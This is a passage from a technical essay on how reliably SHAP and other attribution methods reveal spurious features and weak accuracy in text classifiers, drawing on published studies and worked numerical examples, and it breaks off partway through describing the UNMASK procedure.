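"Weak" can mean three things. A classifier may have low test accuracy, so that it misclassifies many new texts from the same source as its training data. It may have poor accuracy on other data, such as reviews from another website. For example, the DistilBERT model that Bašić and colleagues trained on news articles did well on its test articles but much worse on articles from unseen outlets. Or a classifier may rely on the wrong evidence and still classify most texts correctly.

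### Four steps from an odd word to a weak model

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "period" a high positive score in a film review, and a developer concludes that the model is weak. The conclusion depends on four steps:

1. The attribution is accurate, so "period" really does raise the model's output by about that much.
2. The word does not bear on the label.
3. The model relies on the word in many texts, not only in this one.
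4. That reliance lowers accuracy on the data that matter to the developer.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to show that the model relies on the wrong evidence. Showing that its accuracy is low, on the test set or elsewhere, also requires step 4. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. If any step is false, the model may still be weak, but the score of "period" isn't a good reason to think so.

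Step 1 often fails for long texts when KernelSHAP uses too few samples.

Step 2 is a human judgement, usually about a word taken out of its sentence. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had two annotators label strongly weighted words as genuine or spurious. The annotators agreed on about 96 per cent of the words. But two people can share a wrong intuition, as happened with "problems" and "fit" in product reviews.

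Step 3 fails if the word matters only in a rare phrase, or if the word itself is rare. Removing a word affects only the texts that contain it, so removing one that occurs in 0.5 per cent of the test texts can change test accuracy by at most half a percentage point, however large its score.

Step 4 fails more often than one might expect. In Wang and Culotta's word-count model of film reviews, "Spielberg" had a large positive weight, and "Seagal", a martial-arts actor's name, had a larger negative weight than "failure". They point out that such words often don't reduce test accuracy, because the same correlation exists in the test data.

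In a constructed example, 200 of 10,000 reviews mention Spielberg, and the name changes the model's prediction from negative to positive in 40 of them. If 30 of the 40 are positive, the name corrects 30 predictions and makes 10 wrong, so accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points. If his next film is a flop and only 10 of the 40 are positive, accuracy falls by the same amount. The model is the same in both cases, and so are the SHAP values for any given review. The drop in overall accuracy is small even though the model is wrong about 30 of the 40 reviews. This is why Wang and Culotta separately measure accuracy on texts where a spurious word misleads the model, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg.

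### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

The best evidence for the developer's inference comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They trained several sentiment classifiers on film reviews. In the linear models, the words with the largest weights included "romantic", "will", "my", "has", "both" and "it" for positive reviews, and "horror", "own", "even", "minutes", "your" and "script" for negative ones. These are weights, not SHAP values, but most readers would find the words odd by either measure.

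Kaushik and colleagues then paid online workers to rewrite each review so that the opposite label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. A worker might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and replace a few adjectives. A horror film remained a horror film, so a model that treated "horror" as negative evidence would now be misled by it in a favourable review. The table gives the accuracy of models trained only on original reviews:

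| Model | Original, 1,700 training reviews | Revised, 1,700 training reviews | Original, 19,000 training reviews | Revised, 19,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 74.9% | 47.3% | 84.3% | 42.8% |
| Bi-LSTM (an older neural network) | 79.3% | 55.7% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

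A good test score doesn't rule out poor accuracy on other data. With 1,700 training reviews, the support vector machine classified about four in five original reviews correctly but did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Its accuracy was 7 points below BERT's on original reviews and 31 points below on revised ones. More training data raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by 9 points on original reviews but not on revised ones.

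But the odd words probably explain only part of the fall. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews, the support vector machine's accuracy on original reviews was 57.8 per cent. Training on the remaining text, with all its genre and function words, produced a model only slightly better than guessing.

The new wording may also have caused some of the errors. Some workers added sarcasm or qualifiers such as "supposed to be", which a word-count model can hardly handle. BERT classified reviews as original or revised with 77 per cent accuracy, so the two sets differ in style.

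Ordinary texts from other sources are a fairer test. A support vector machine trained on 3,400 original film reviews was 85.1 per cent accurate on such reviews, 81.8 on Yelp reviews, 74.7 on Amazon reviews and 61.2 on tweets. Replacing half of its training reviews with revised ones raised accuracy on the three other sources by between 2 and 6 points and lowered it on original film reviews by 1.4 points. Across five types of model and the same three sources, the mixed training data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. This supports step 4 for data from other sources, although the revised reviews may also have helped by exposing the models to new ways of expressing an opinion.

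### Do more accurate classifiers agree better with people?

If implausible attributions were a sign of low accuracy, more accurate classifiers should have more plausible attributions. Researchers can test this with datasets in which people have highlighted the words that justify each label. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected about 20,000 social media posts and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, people also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average between five and six per post.

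The researchers explained six classifiers with LIME and compared the explanations with the highlights in three ways. Token F1 measures agreement on individual words. AUPRC measures how well the LIME scores rank highlighted words above the others. IOU F1 counts a highlighted passage as found only if its overlap with a passage LIME selected is more than half of the two passages combined.

| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | IOU F1 |
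|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 59.5% | 0.361 | 0.605 | 0.162 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 62.1% | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.162 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 62.7% | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.167 |
| Recurrent network with attention, trained on highlights | 62.9% | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.174 |
| BERT | 69.0% | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.118 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 69.8% | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.112 |

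Mathew and colleagues conclude that models with good accuracy do not always have plausible explanations, but the table is more ambiguous. Across the six models, accuracy correlates at 0.97 with token F1 and −0.91 with IOU F1, so whether more accurate models have more plausible explanations depends on the measure. Both correlations mainly reflect the difference between BERT and the older networks, and six models are too few for a general rule.

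In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) used SHAP on the same posts. Accuracy was 67 per cent for BERT, 69 for RoBERTa and 76 for a modified RoBERTa, and the AUPRC of their SHAP values rose in the same order, from 0.43 to 0.48 and 0.52. This supports a link between accuracy and plausibility, but the modified model had learned from the highlights. The paper also gives the ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy as 69 per cent in one place and 75 in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

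Models with almost the same accuracy can have very different explanations. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on these posts, using different methods to direct its attention to the highlighted words. Two versions were 69.8 and 69.6 per cent accurate, but IOU F1 was 0.12 for one and 0.54 for the other. On Portuguese posts, two versions that were both about 90 per cent accurate scored 0.11 and 0.72. The explanations were attention weights, which the training adjusted directly, so SHAP values might differ less between versions.

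Larger models are usually more accurate, but their attributions don't seem to match human highlights any better. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, found that agreement with human highlights tended to fall as model size increased among 16 transformers. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) reports no correlation between accuracy and agreement on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. An apparent correlation came entirely from word-count models, which had both low accuracy and low agreement.

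Another way to test the link is to make explanations more plausible and see whether accuracy improves. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) did this in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. One of their original classifiers, a DistilBERT model, separated hateful from normal posts with 84.8 per cent accuracy, but some of its explanations were unreasonable. They then trained new versions of their classifiers to respond more strongly to highlighted words than to random ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, agreement with the highlights improved and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers chose these versions by hand from their test results, which may have made the losses in accuracy look smaller.

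In the ninth combination, a word-count model of the hateful posts, AUPRC rose by 7 points and test accuracy fell by 9, so the model with the less plausible explanations was more accurate. The words that people had not highlighted were evidently useful for classifying the test posts.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, directed the attention of four small transformers to human highlights on 14 tasks. Average performance improved on only six to eight tasks, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was in BERT's recognition of arguments about topics absent from its training data, where its F1 score rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. This is consistent with the idea that relying on implausible evidence mainly hurts accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the other three models showed no such benefit.

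Human highlights are also an uncertain standard. For the English posts, Muscato and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 between annotators on which words to highlight, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Jakobsen and colleagues found systematic differences between groups of annotators, and models agreed best with older and white annotators. An explanation that looks implausible to one reader may match another reader's reasons well.

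### Plausible explanations of bad models

The opposite mistake is to trust a model because its explanations look sensible. A word-count model that gives "great" a high positive weight has a plausible explanation for "a great film", but it may classify "not a great film" as positive too. Every highlighted word can be relevant to sentiment even when the model can't handle negation.

A developer may also not see the odd explanations. If a spurious word occurs in 1 per cent of reviews, there is an 82 per cent chance that a random sample of 20 reviews will not contain it.

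People tend to accept explanations that match their expectations. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts decided whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it. Some saw the model itself and found it untrustworthy. Others saw one of three explanations of it, and two of these led people to trust it. Their trust depended mostly on whether the explanation included race and gender. The experiment shows that people may approve a model they would otherwise reject if the explanation leaves out the features they are worried about. But the model wasn't a text classifier, and the explanations were deliberately misleading, so the experiment doesn't measure how often accurate SHAP values mislead people.

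Similar errors occur without deliberate deception. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of image classifiers, people who saw explanations tended to believe that even wrong predictions were correct. To avoid such errors, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues recommend turning an impression of the model into a hypothesis and testing it, in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023). For example, the hypothesis could be that the score of "great" falls after "not", which could be tested on a handful of sentences.

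### How strong is each pattern as evidence?

A pattern in the attributions is evidence of weakness only to the extent that it is more common in weak models than in sound ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{weak})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{sound})}$$

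A single odd word is probably weaker evidence of a weak model than the same odd words scoring high in most texts, because almost any classifier has an odd explanation somewhere. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30 per cent of classifiers are weak. If 90 per cent of weak models and 80 per cent of sound ones have at least one odd word in 20 explanations, finding one raises the probability that the model is weak only to 33 per cent. If 60 per cent of weak models but 10 per cent of sound ones give high scores to the same odd words in most texts, finding that pattern raises the probability to 72 per cent.

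The following ratings are a judgement based on the evidence above:

| Pattern | Low test accuracy | Poor accuracy on other data | Reliance on the wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One odd word in one text | Almost none | Very weak | Weak |
| Many odd words across many texts | Weak | Moderate | Strong, if the scores are accurate and the words irrelevant |
| Extreme values | Almost none | Weak | Weak |
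| Different scores when the explainer is rerun | None | None | None |
| Different scores after retraining | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak |

No pattern of attributions is strong evidence of low test accuracy, which a developer can measure directly with labelled texts. Large attributions to many odd words are a better reason to test the model on other data, as the film-review classifiers show.

Even a correct extreme value may belong to a rare word. Such a word has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can decide the class of a short text by itself, so texts that contain it are worth checking individually.

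Differences between reruns come only from calculation error, but differences between retrained models are harder to interpret, partly because people differ too. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) compared 42 people who highlighted words in ten French press articles with 100 retrained versions of CamemBERT, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. The first 26 readers all agreed on whether each article was news or opinion, but their highlights still varied. People agreed with each other more than the models did on the most important words, but less when the comparison included every word. The models' explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not SHAP.

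The web-text class with no stable keywords was also the class its model predicted worst. In the 2026 comparison, the more accurate classifier also had the more stable explanations. However, other differences could explain both results. Disagreement after retraining is more useful for choosing new texts to test, such as reviews that contain "edge" without "seat".

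## How reliably do attributions reveal a spurious feature?

Nobody knows every spurious feature that an ordinary classifier has learned, so researchers can't directly count how many SHAP misses. Instead, they insert a cue that predicts the label into the training data, train a classifier until it must be using the cue, and check whether the attributions rank the cue first. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because researchers know what the model relies on, which they can't learn from human highlights.

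### Forcing a model to use the cue

A spurious cue added to the training data is a fair test of attributions only if the model relies on it. Suppose the made-up word "zorp" appears in every positive training review and in no negative one. A classifier could still recognise most positive reviews by their praise, so a low score for "zorp" might be correct.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by first weakening the link between the inputs and their labels. For two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then insert the cue according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue can't be expected to be right more often than the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, that is half the time, so a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy must be using the cue. They then measure how much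 of the total attribution falls on F, the set of features that the cue can affect:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here sᵢ is the score of feature i and D is the number of features. If the cue is the only useful information, the share should be close to 100 per cent.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original labels and made each dataset 20 per cent larger by adding synthetic examples, which were real texts with an inserted cue and a label determined by that cue. The texts were film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT models trained on the mixtures classified at least 99.7 per cent of synthetic test texts correctly, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on the original data. On ordinary test texts, training on the mixtures lowered BERT's accuracy by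 less than one percentage point on average, so a developer who checked only test accuracy would hardly notice the shortcut.

### How much credit the cue receives

Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP on images, not text. They trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species at r = 0.5, using artefacts such as watermarks or blurring as the cue. In the networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, SHAP placed 69 per cent of its attribution on the affected regions. These regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so random scores would have placed 40 per cent there, and ideal scores nearly 100. SHAP did best of the five methods, but its success depended strongly on the artefact, and it found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones.

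The share of attribution can understate how well SHAP reveals a planted word in a long input, because small errors on the other tokens add up. Suppose a planted word has a SHAP value of 1.0 in a 200-token review and every other token has an exact value of zero. If the estimates for the other 199 tokens have errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the planted word gets only about 17 per cent of the total. It still ranks first every time, so a developer who reads the top of the list would find it.

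For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights in an older kind of neural network that classified beer reviews. They replaced every article with "the" in one class and with "a" in the other. The classifier was more than 97 per cent accurate, yet articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention. In another experiment, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, these received an average of 12 per cent of the attention, while the uninformative articles in the first half received about 13 per cent. These results are strong evidence against reading attention as attribution, but they don't show how SHAP would have performed.

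### Single words, pairs and word order

Bastings and colleagues compared three kinds of cue. The simplest was a single token that determines the label. In the contextual version, the token counts only if a second token is also present. In the ordered version, two tokens appear in every synthetic text, and the label depends on which comes first. Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that an explanation puts at the top of its list, looking at one token for the single cue and two for the others. The table gives averages over the three datasets for BERT, with the better settings of each method:

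| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 partial texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

SHAP was not among the methods tested, and the closest to it was LIME, which is also based on regression. LIME nearly always found single-token cues, but only three quarters of the tokens in two-token cues. Gradient length did best for BERT, though it has no sign, so it can't show which class a token supports. With an LSTM, an older network, gradient length's precision on two-token cues fell to about 0.5, so a method that works well on one type of classifier may not work on another.

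The replacement token also mattered here. LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data. All these results come from one training run per model.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* has the most direct test of SHAP on words. It instructed each model to classify a short clinical note as urgent if the note contained a code word such as "saffron". With one code word, every attribution method found it with a precision of at least 0.95. When either of two code words was enough and both were present, precision was 0.64 for deleting one word at a time, 0.74 for LIME and at least 0.97 for KernelSHAP. With three such words, LIME fell to 0.49, while KernelSHAP stayed at 0.97 or above.

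Deleting one word fails here because the other keeps the prediction unchanged, but KernelSHAP also tests partial texts in which both are missing. The result is encouraging but close to a best case for SHAP. The notes were short, the code words had nothing to do with medicine, and the models followed a written rule instead of learning a correlation from data. The explanations also covered only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

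Finding the words doesn't reveal the rule. Suppose one model adds 4 to the log-odds if a text contains "saffron" or "velvet", and another adds 4 only if it contains both. In a text with both words, each word gets a SHAP value of +2 from either model. The earlier four-run test for "waste" and "time" can separate the two rules. Applied to texts that contain only the code words a and b, it is:

$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

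The result is −4 for the first model and +4 for the second. In the experiments, the sign was correct in 98 to 100 per cent of cases.

In another experiment in the same study, language models predicted a small decision model's decisions from its explanations. Ten notes contained only one of two required code words. A 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma got all ten wrong when given only SHAP scores, but all ten right when also given the sign of the interaction. Of the three other models that made predictions, one improved about as much and two hardly improved. SHAP can also give both tokens of an ordered pair high scores without showing that swapping them would reverse the label.

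### Shortcuts nobody knows to look for

In these tests, the researcher already suspects a word and looks up its score. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They used images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They tested four gradient-based methods and two other types of explanation, but not SHAP.

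When an image contained the spurious tag, the gradient-based methods usually highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues also used images without the tag to compare explanations of a model that relied on it with those of a normal model. The explanations differed, but they also differ between retrained models, so a user couldn't have treated the difference as a reliable sign of the shortcut. When the spurious feature was blurring, it was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

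They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, one of the gradient-based methods. The explanation may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Telling participants about possible shortcuts didn't change the median for SmoothGrad. The median fell to 2 only when participants had this warning and saw a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

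*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But a method that examines only the current input can't highlight a cue missing from that input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a misclassified image. The network had learned to rely on an artificial patch, but the image didn't contain the patch, so the heat map couldn't show it. Similarly, SHAP can reveal a film classifier's reliance on an actor's name only in reviews that mention the actor.

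A spurious feature can affect a classifier even when it is rare in the training data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in 0.3 per cent of training reviews, inserting the actor's name associated with negative reviews into positive test reviews reduced accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent. Names in only 0.1 per cent of training reviews, or about 25 reviews, still had a clear effect.

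If a cue occurs in a share q of texts, the number of randomly chosen texts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

A developer would need to explain about 300 texts to be likely to see a cue that appears in 1 per cent of them, and about 3,000 for a cue in 0.1 per cent. At the speed Yang and colleagues measured for KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, explaining 3,000 Yelp reviews would take more than four days. The developer would still have to recognise the cue as a problem. Eshuijs and colleagues found that LIME separated shortcut names from random names well, but their test compared the scores of names whose role they already knew.

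### Screening for unusual explanations

A program can look for unusual explanations instead of a particular cue. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that take both an image and a text. Word-level SHAP treats each word as a separate contributor, but this method has only two contributors, the whole image and the whole text. Instead of masking them, it uses generative models to edit the image and text until the prediction changes, then substitutes the edited versions for the originals.

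The method then calculates the effect of restoring the original image alone, the effect of restoring the text alone, and their interaction, using the same formula as for the two code words. Ordinary SHAP would split the interaction equally between image and text. Hasić and colleagues keep it separate, compare the three numbers with those for a reference set of inputs, and flag the most unusual cases. Their text shortcut was a line beginning "Site:" that revealed the class of a handwritten digit in 2 per cent of inputs. The shortcut raised the text's average share of the attribution from 41 to 73 per cent.

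| Threshold for flagging | Text shortcuts flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 73.8% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 81.0% | 4.4% |

These figures come from very few inputs. The percentages are consistent with 14 shortcut cases explained three times each, and there were 15 inputs without a shortcut. Zero false alarms among 15 inputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18 per cent. The method may also miss common shortcuts, because they would also appear in the reference inputs and so look normal.

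Hasić and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP on the same classifiers. To measure how precisely each method located the "Site:" line, they divided the overlap between the highlighted text and the line by the total text covered by either. KernelSHAP scored 0.62 and their own method scored 1.00. The flagging step can't identify a suspicious word, so a user still has to inspect the edits. The step also requires two kinds of input, which a text-only classifier doesn't have.

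### Why attributions miss shortcuts

Some shortcuts are spread across many words. Suppose a review contains 12 instances of "the" and a model adds 4 to the log-odds if at least one is visible. Each "the" then gets a SHAP value of only +0.33, and an ordinary sentiment word could easily rank above all of them. When the shortcut is a writing style, each word's score can be even smaller. Adding up the scores for all articles or all punctuation marks can expose such a cue, but only if the developer thinks of the right group. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

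A cue can also be the absence of something. In a word-count model, SHAP also scores absent words. Suppose presence counts as 1, and "regards" has a weight of 3 and occurs in 90 per cent of background emails. An email without the word gets 3 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7 for it, while an email with the word gets only +0.3. When SHAP explains a transformer by masking, a missing word has no score, as in the earlier example of a class defined by the absence of "John". Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

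*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) provides related evidence by applying SHAP to GPT-2's internal features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences in each of two ways. After they added a clause with clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The model's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletions, so these edits usually had an effect that SHAP couldn't trace to particular features. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly.

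Other spurious cues look too natural to arouse suspicion. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". SHAP might correctly attribute most of the prediction to the rating, and most readers would find that reasonable. The classifier could still do badly on a website where reviewers don't write ratings in the text. The published precision figures were measured with planted tokens that occur nowhere else and don't look natural in this way, so they are a poor guide to what a person would notice.

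A shortcut can be hard to spot when its effect is split among correlated words. If the line "Viewing period: 3–9 March" lowers the log-odds by 3 and its five words and numbers share the effect equally, each gets only −0.6. Because the words always occur together in training, the model might instead rely on "viewing" alone. SHAP would then correctly attribute the effect to "viewing", but that word is unremarkable in a film review, so the developer might never suspect the website's template. Explanations can also be manipulated, so SHAP may not expose a shortcut that someone has deliberately hidden.

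### False alarms

An explanation can also highlight a cue that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely explanations of tagged images resembled an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. For plain gradient explanations of dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that didn't, so a user would have been at least as likely to conclude that the second model relied on the tag.

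Exact SHAP values give some protection against this error, because a word's value is zero if hiding it never changes the output, whichever other words are visible. But estimating the values by sampling can still give such a word a nonzero score, and so can using a replacement token that itself affects the output. A developer may also mistake a useful word for a shortcut, as readers did with "problems" in product reviews.

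Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when a developer checks many words. Suppose a search covers 1,000 words, of which three are real shortcuts. If it detects 80 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other words, it will flag about 12 words, and only two or three of them will be shortcuts. The flagged words are therefore only candidates, which still need to be tested by editing the text.

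### Rehearsing on a known shortcut

Comparing several attribution methods may not settle whether a word is a shortcut. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues analyzed, "eastwood" scored highest of all tokens by gradient length and lowest by LIME. Methods can also agree and still be inaccurate. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that three methods agreed moderately to strongly on which internal features mattered, but their rankings poorly matched the measured effects of changing those features.

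Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing the real model. The developer trains a copy of the model on data with a planted cue, confirms that the copy relies on the cue, and explains the copy's predictions with the method intended for the real model. With SHAP, the masking, output scale and number of samples should be the same for both models. The planted cue should also resemble the suspected one, so a made-up token is a poor substitute for a website's template or a missing sign-off.

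It is useful to measure how often the cue ranks among the top five words in texts that contain it. If it does so in 95 of 100 texts, failing to find a similar cue in the real model is informative, but if it does so in only 30, that failure means little. Explaining more texts helps less than one might expect, because the method may miss the same cue in most of them for the same reason.

The copy should not depend entirely on the planted cue if the real model probably relies on its shortcut only in part. A value of r between 0.5 and 1 keeps some of the original evidence useful. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much of a nearly perfect classifier's accuracy the planted cue should then account for, by applying the Shapley formula to accuracy instead of a single prediction:

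$$\text{share of the planted cue}\ \ge\ 1.5-r$$

With r = 0.8, at least 70 per cent of the attribution should go to the cue. In the bird images, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its attribution to the other artefacts showed no such trend. A trial run with only one kind of cue could therefore make SHAP look more reliable than it is.

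## How is a suspected spurious feature confirmed and removed?

In this hypothetical case, a developer has fine-tuned a BERT-sized classifier on 20,000 short film reviews, half of them positive. In 50 test reviews that contain "time", KernelSHAP gives the word a mean value of +0.6 in log-odds for the positive class. The developer suspects that "time" is a spurious feature and runs seven checks, starting with those that need no new texts.

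| Check | Result | What would clear the word |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with permutation sampling | Mean +0.58, standard error 0.07 | A mean within 0.14 of zero |
| Hide words with the attention mask instead of the mask token | Mean +0.55 | A mean near zero or below it |
| Score "time" in all 400 test reviews that contain it | +0.98 in 240 reviews with a "Running time" line, +0.03 in the other 160 | Means near zero in both groups |
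| Count labels in the training data | Positive: 480 of 600 reviews with the line, 198 of 400 others with "time" | About half positive in both groups |
| Edit the line out | Log-odds fall by 1.3, against 0.1 for a control edit | A fall no larger than the control's |
| Retrain with five new seeds | Falls of 1.1 to 1.5 in all five copies | Nothing for the original copy, but small falls elsewhere would suggest an accident of training |
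| Test on 1,000 reviews from another website | 84% accuracy with the line, 88% without it | Equal accuracy, which would clear the line of doing harm there |

For a word-count model, the second check would use a new background sample instead of a new mask.

After the third result, the developer stops suspecting the ordinary word "time". In the 160 ordinary reviews, its values have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean runs from −0.03 to +0.09, which includes zero. The overall mean of +0.6 came from a line such as "Running time: 104 minutes", which one website prints above its reviews. The words in this line together score +1.4, close to ln(480/120) = 1.39, the evidence that the line provides in the training data.

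For the fourth check, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, provide a simple test of whether a label share could be due to chance:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of positive reviews among the n that contain the feature, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, 0.5 in this case. The line has a z of 14.7, and the other uses of "time" have a z of −0.2. If the developer tests 20,000 words and wants at most a 1 per cent risk of any false alarm, the threshold for z is about 4.9. Counting all 1,000 reviews with "time" together would give a z of 11.3, so a developer who ignored context would wrongly flag the word itself.

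A high z shows that a word is linked to a class in the data, but models differ in how much they use such links. Gardner and colleagues tested two transformers on single-word inputs. On SNLI, high-z words raised the predicted probability of the associated class by 8 to 15 percentage points more than low-z words did. On a smaller inference dataset, with a different model, the difference was only 2 points.

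The fifth check directly tests whether the classifier uses the running-time line. The developer deletes the line from the 240 test reviews, confirms that each review still expresses the same opinion, and compares the predictions. Because any deletion may change the output a little, the developer separately deletes another neutral line, such as "Country: France", as a control. Without the running time, 30 predictions change from positive to negative, of which 18 become wrong and 12 become correct. The line helps the classifier on reviews from the original website, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed that the classifier relies on it.

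The other website prints the same line, but half of its reviews with the line are negative. Deleting the line from these reviews corrects 62 predictions and makes 22 correct ones wrong. This confirms that the classifier relies on the line and that doing so lowers its accuracy on other data.

### Comparing matched sentences

Editing takes effort, so Wang and Culotta look for natural comparisons in the existing data. For each sentence with a suspected word, they take up to five words on either side and use BERT's internal vectors to find the most similar context around a different word. They then compare the two labels, coded as +1 and −1:

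$$\tau_w=\frac1N\sum_{s\,\ni\,w}\left(y_s-y_{s^*}\right)$$

N is the number of sentences s that contain word w, and s* is the best match for s. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is from a positive sentence, and its match, with "rare" instead of "refreshing", is from a negative one. The labels differ by 2, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine evidence. A sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matches one with "kevin" in place of "spielberg", and both are positive. The difference of 0 suggests that "spielberg" is spurious.

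Many words have no close match, so Wang and Culotta don't rely on τ alone. They train a second classifier to sort words into spurious and genuine, using τ, the similarity of the matches, the word's original weight and some related measures. People labelled between 113 and 264 words per dataset as training examples. The table gives the AUC for ranking spurious words above genuine ones:

| Words tested | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset for the same task |
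|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

According to the paper's text, the tweets lost accuracy in transfer, but its table shows the loss for the comments. Two of the four word classifiers did better after transfer, which suggests that labelling words for one dataset can make it unnecessary to label them again for another. An AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 is high enough for deciding which words to examine first but too low for deleting words automatically.

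Matching can also fail for the "Running time" line, because ten neighbouring words don't reveal which website a review came from. If every review with the line is from a site where 80 per cent of such reviews are positive, and the best matches are from sites with an even split, τ is 0.6. The website, which is the confounder that makes the line spurious, would then also make it look like genuine evidence. Matches can also differ in label because of words outside the compared passage, since the label belongs to the whole sentence.

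### UNMASK

The developer in the constructed case began with a suspicion. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure that also proposes the suspects. It has four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
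2. A statistical filter runs every rule on the examples. A pattern must be significantly associated with a label in 70 per cent of the data, after a correction for multiple tests, and again in the other 30 per cent. The procedure keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
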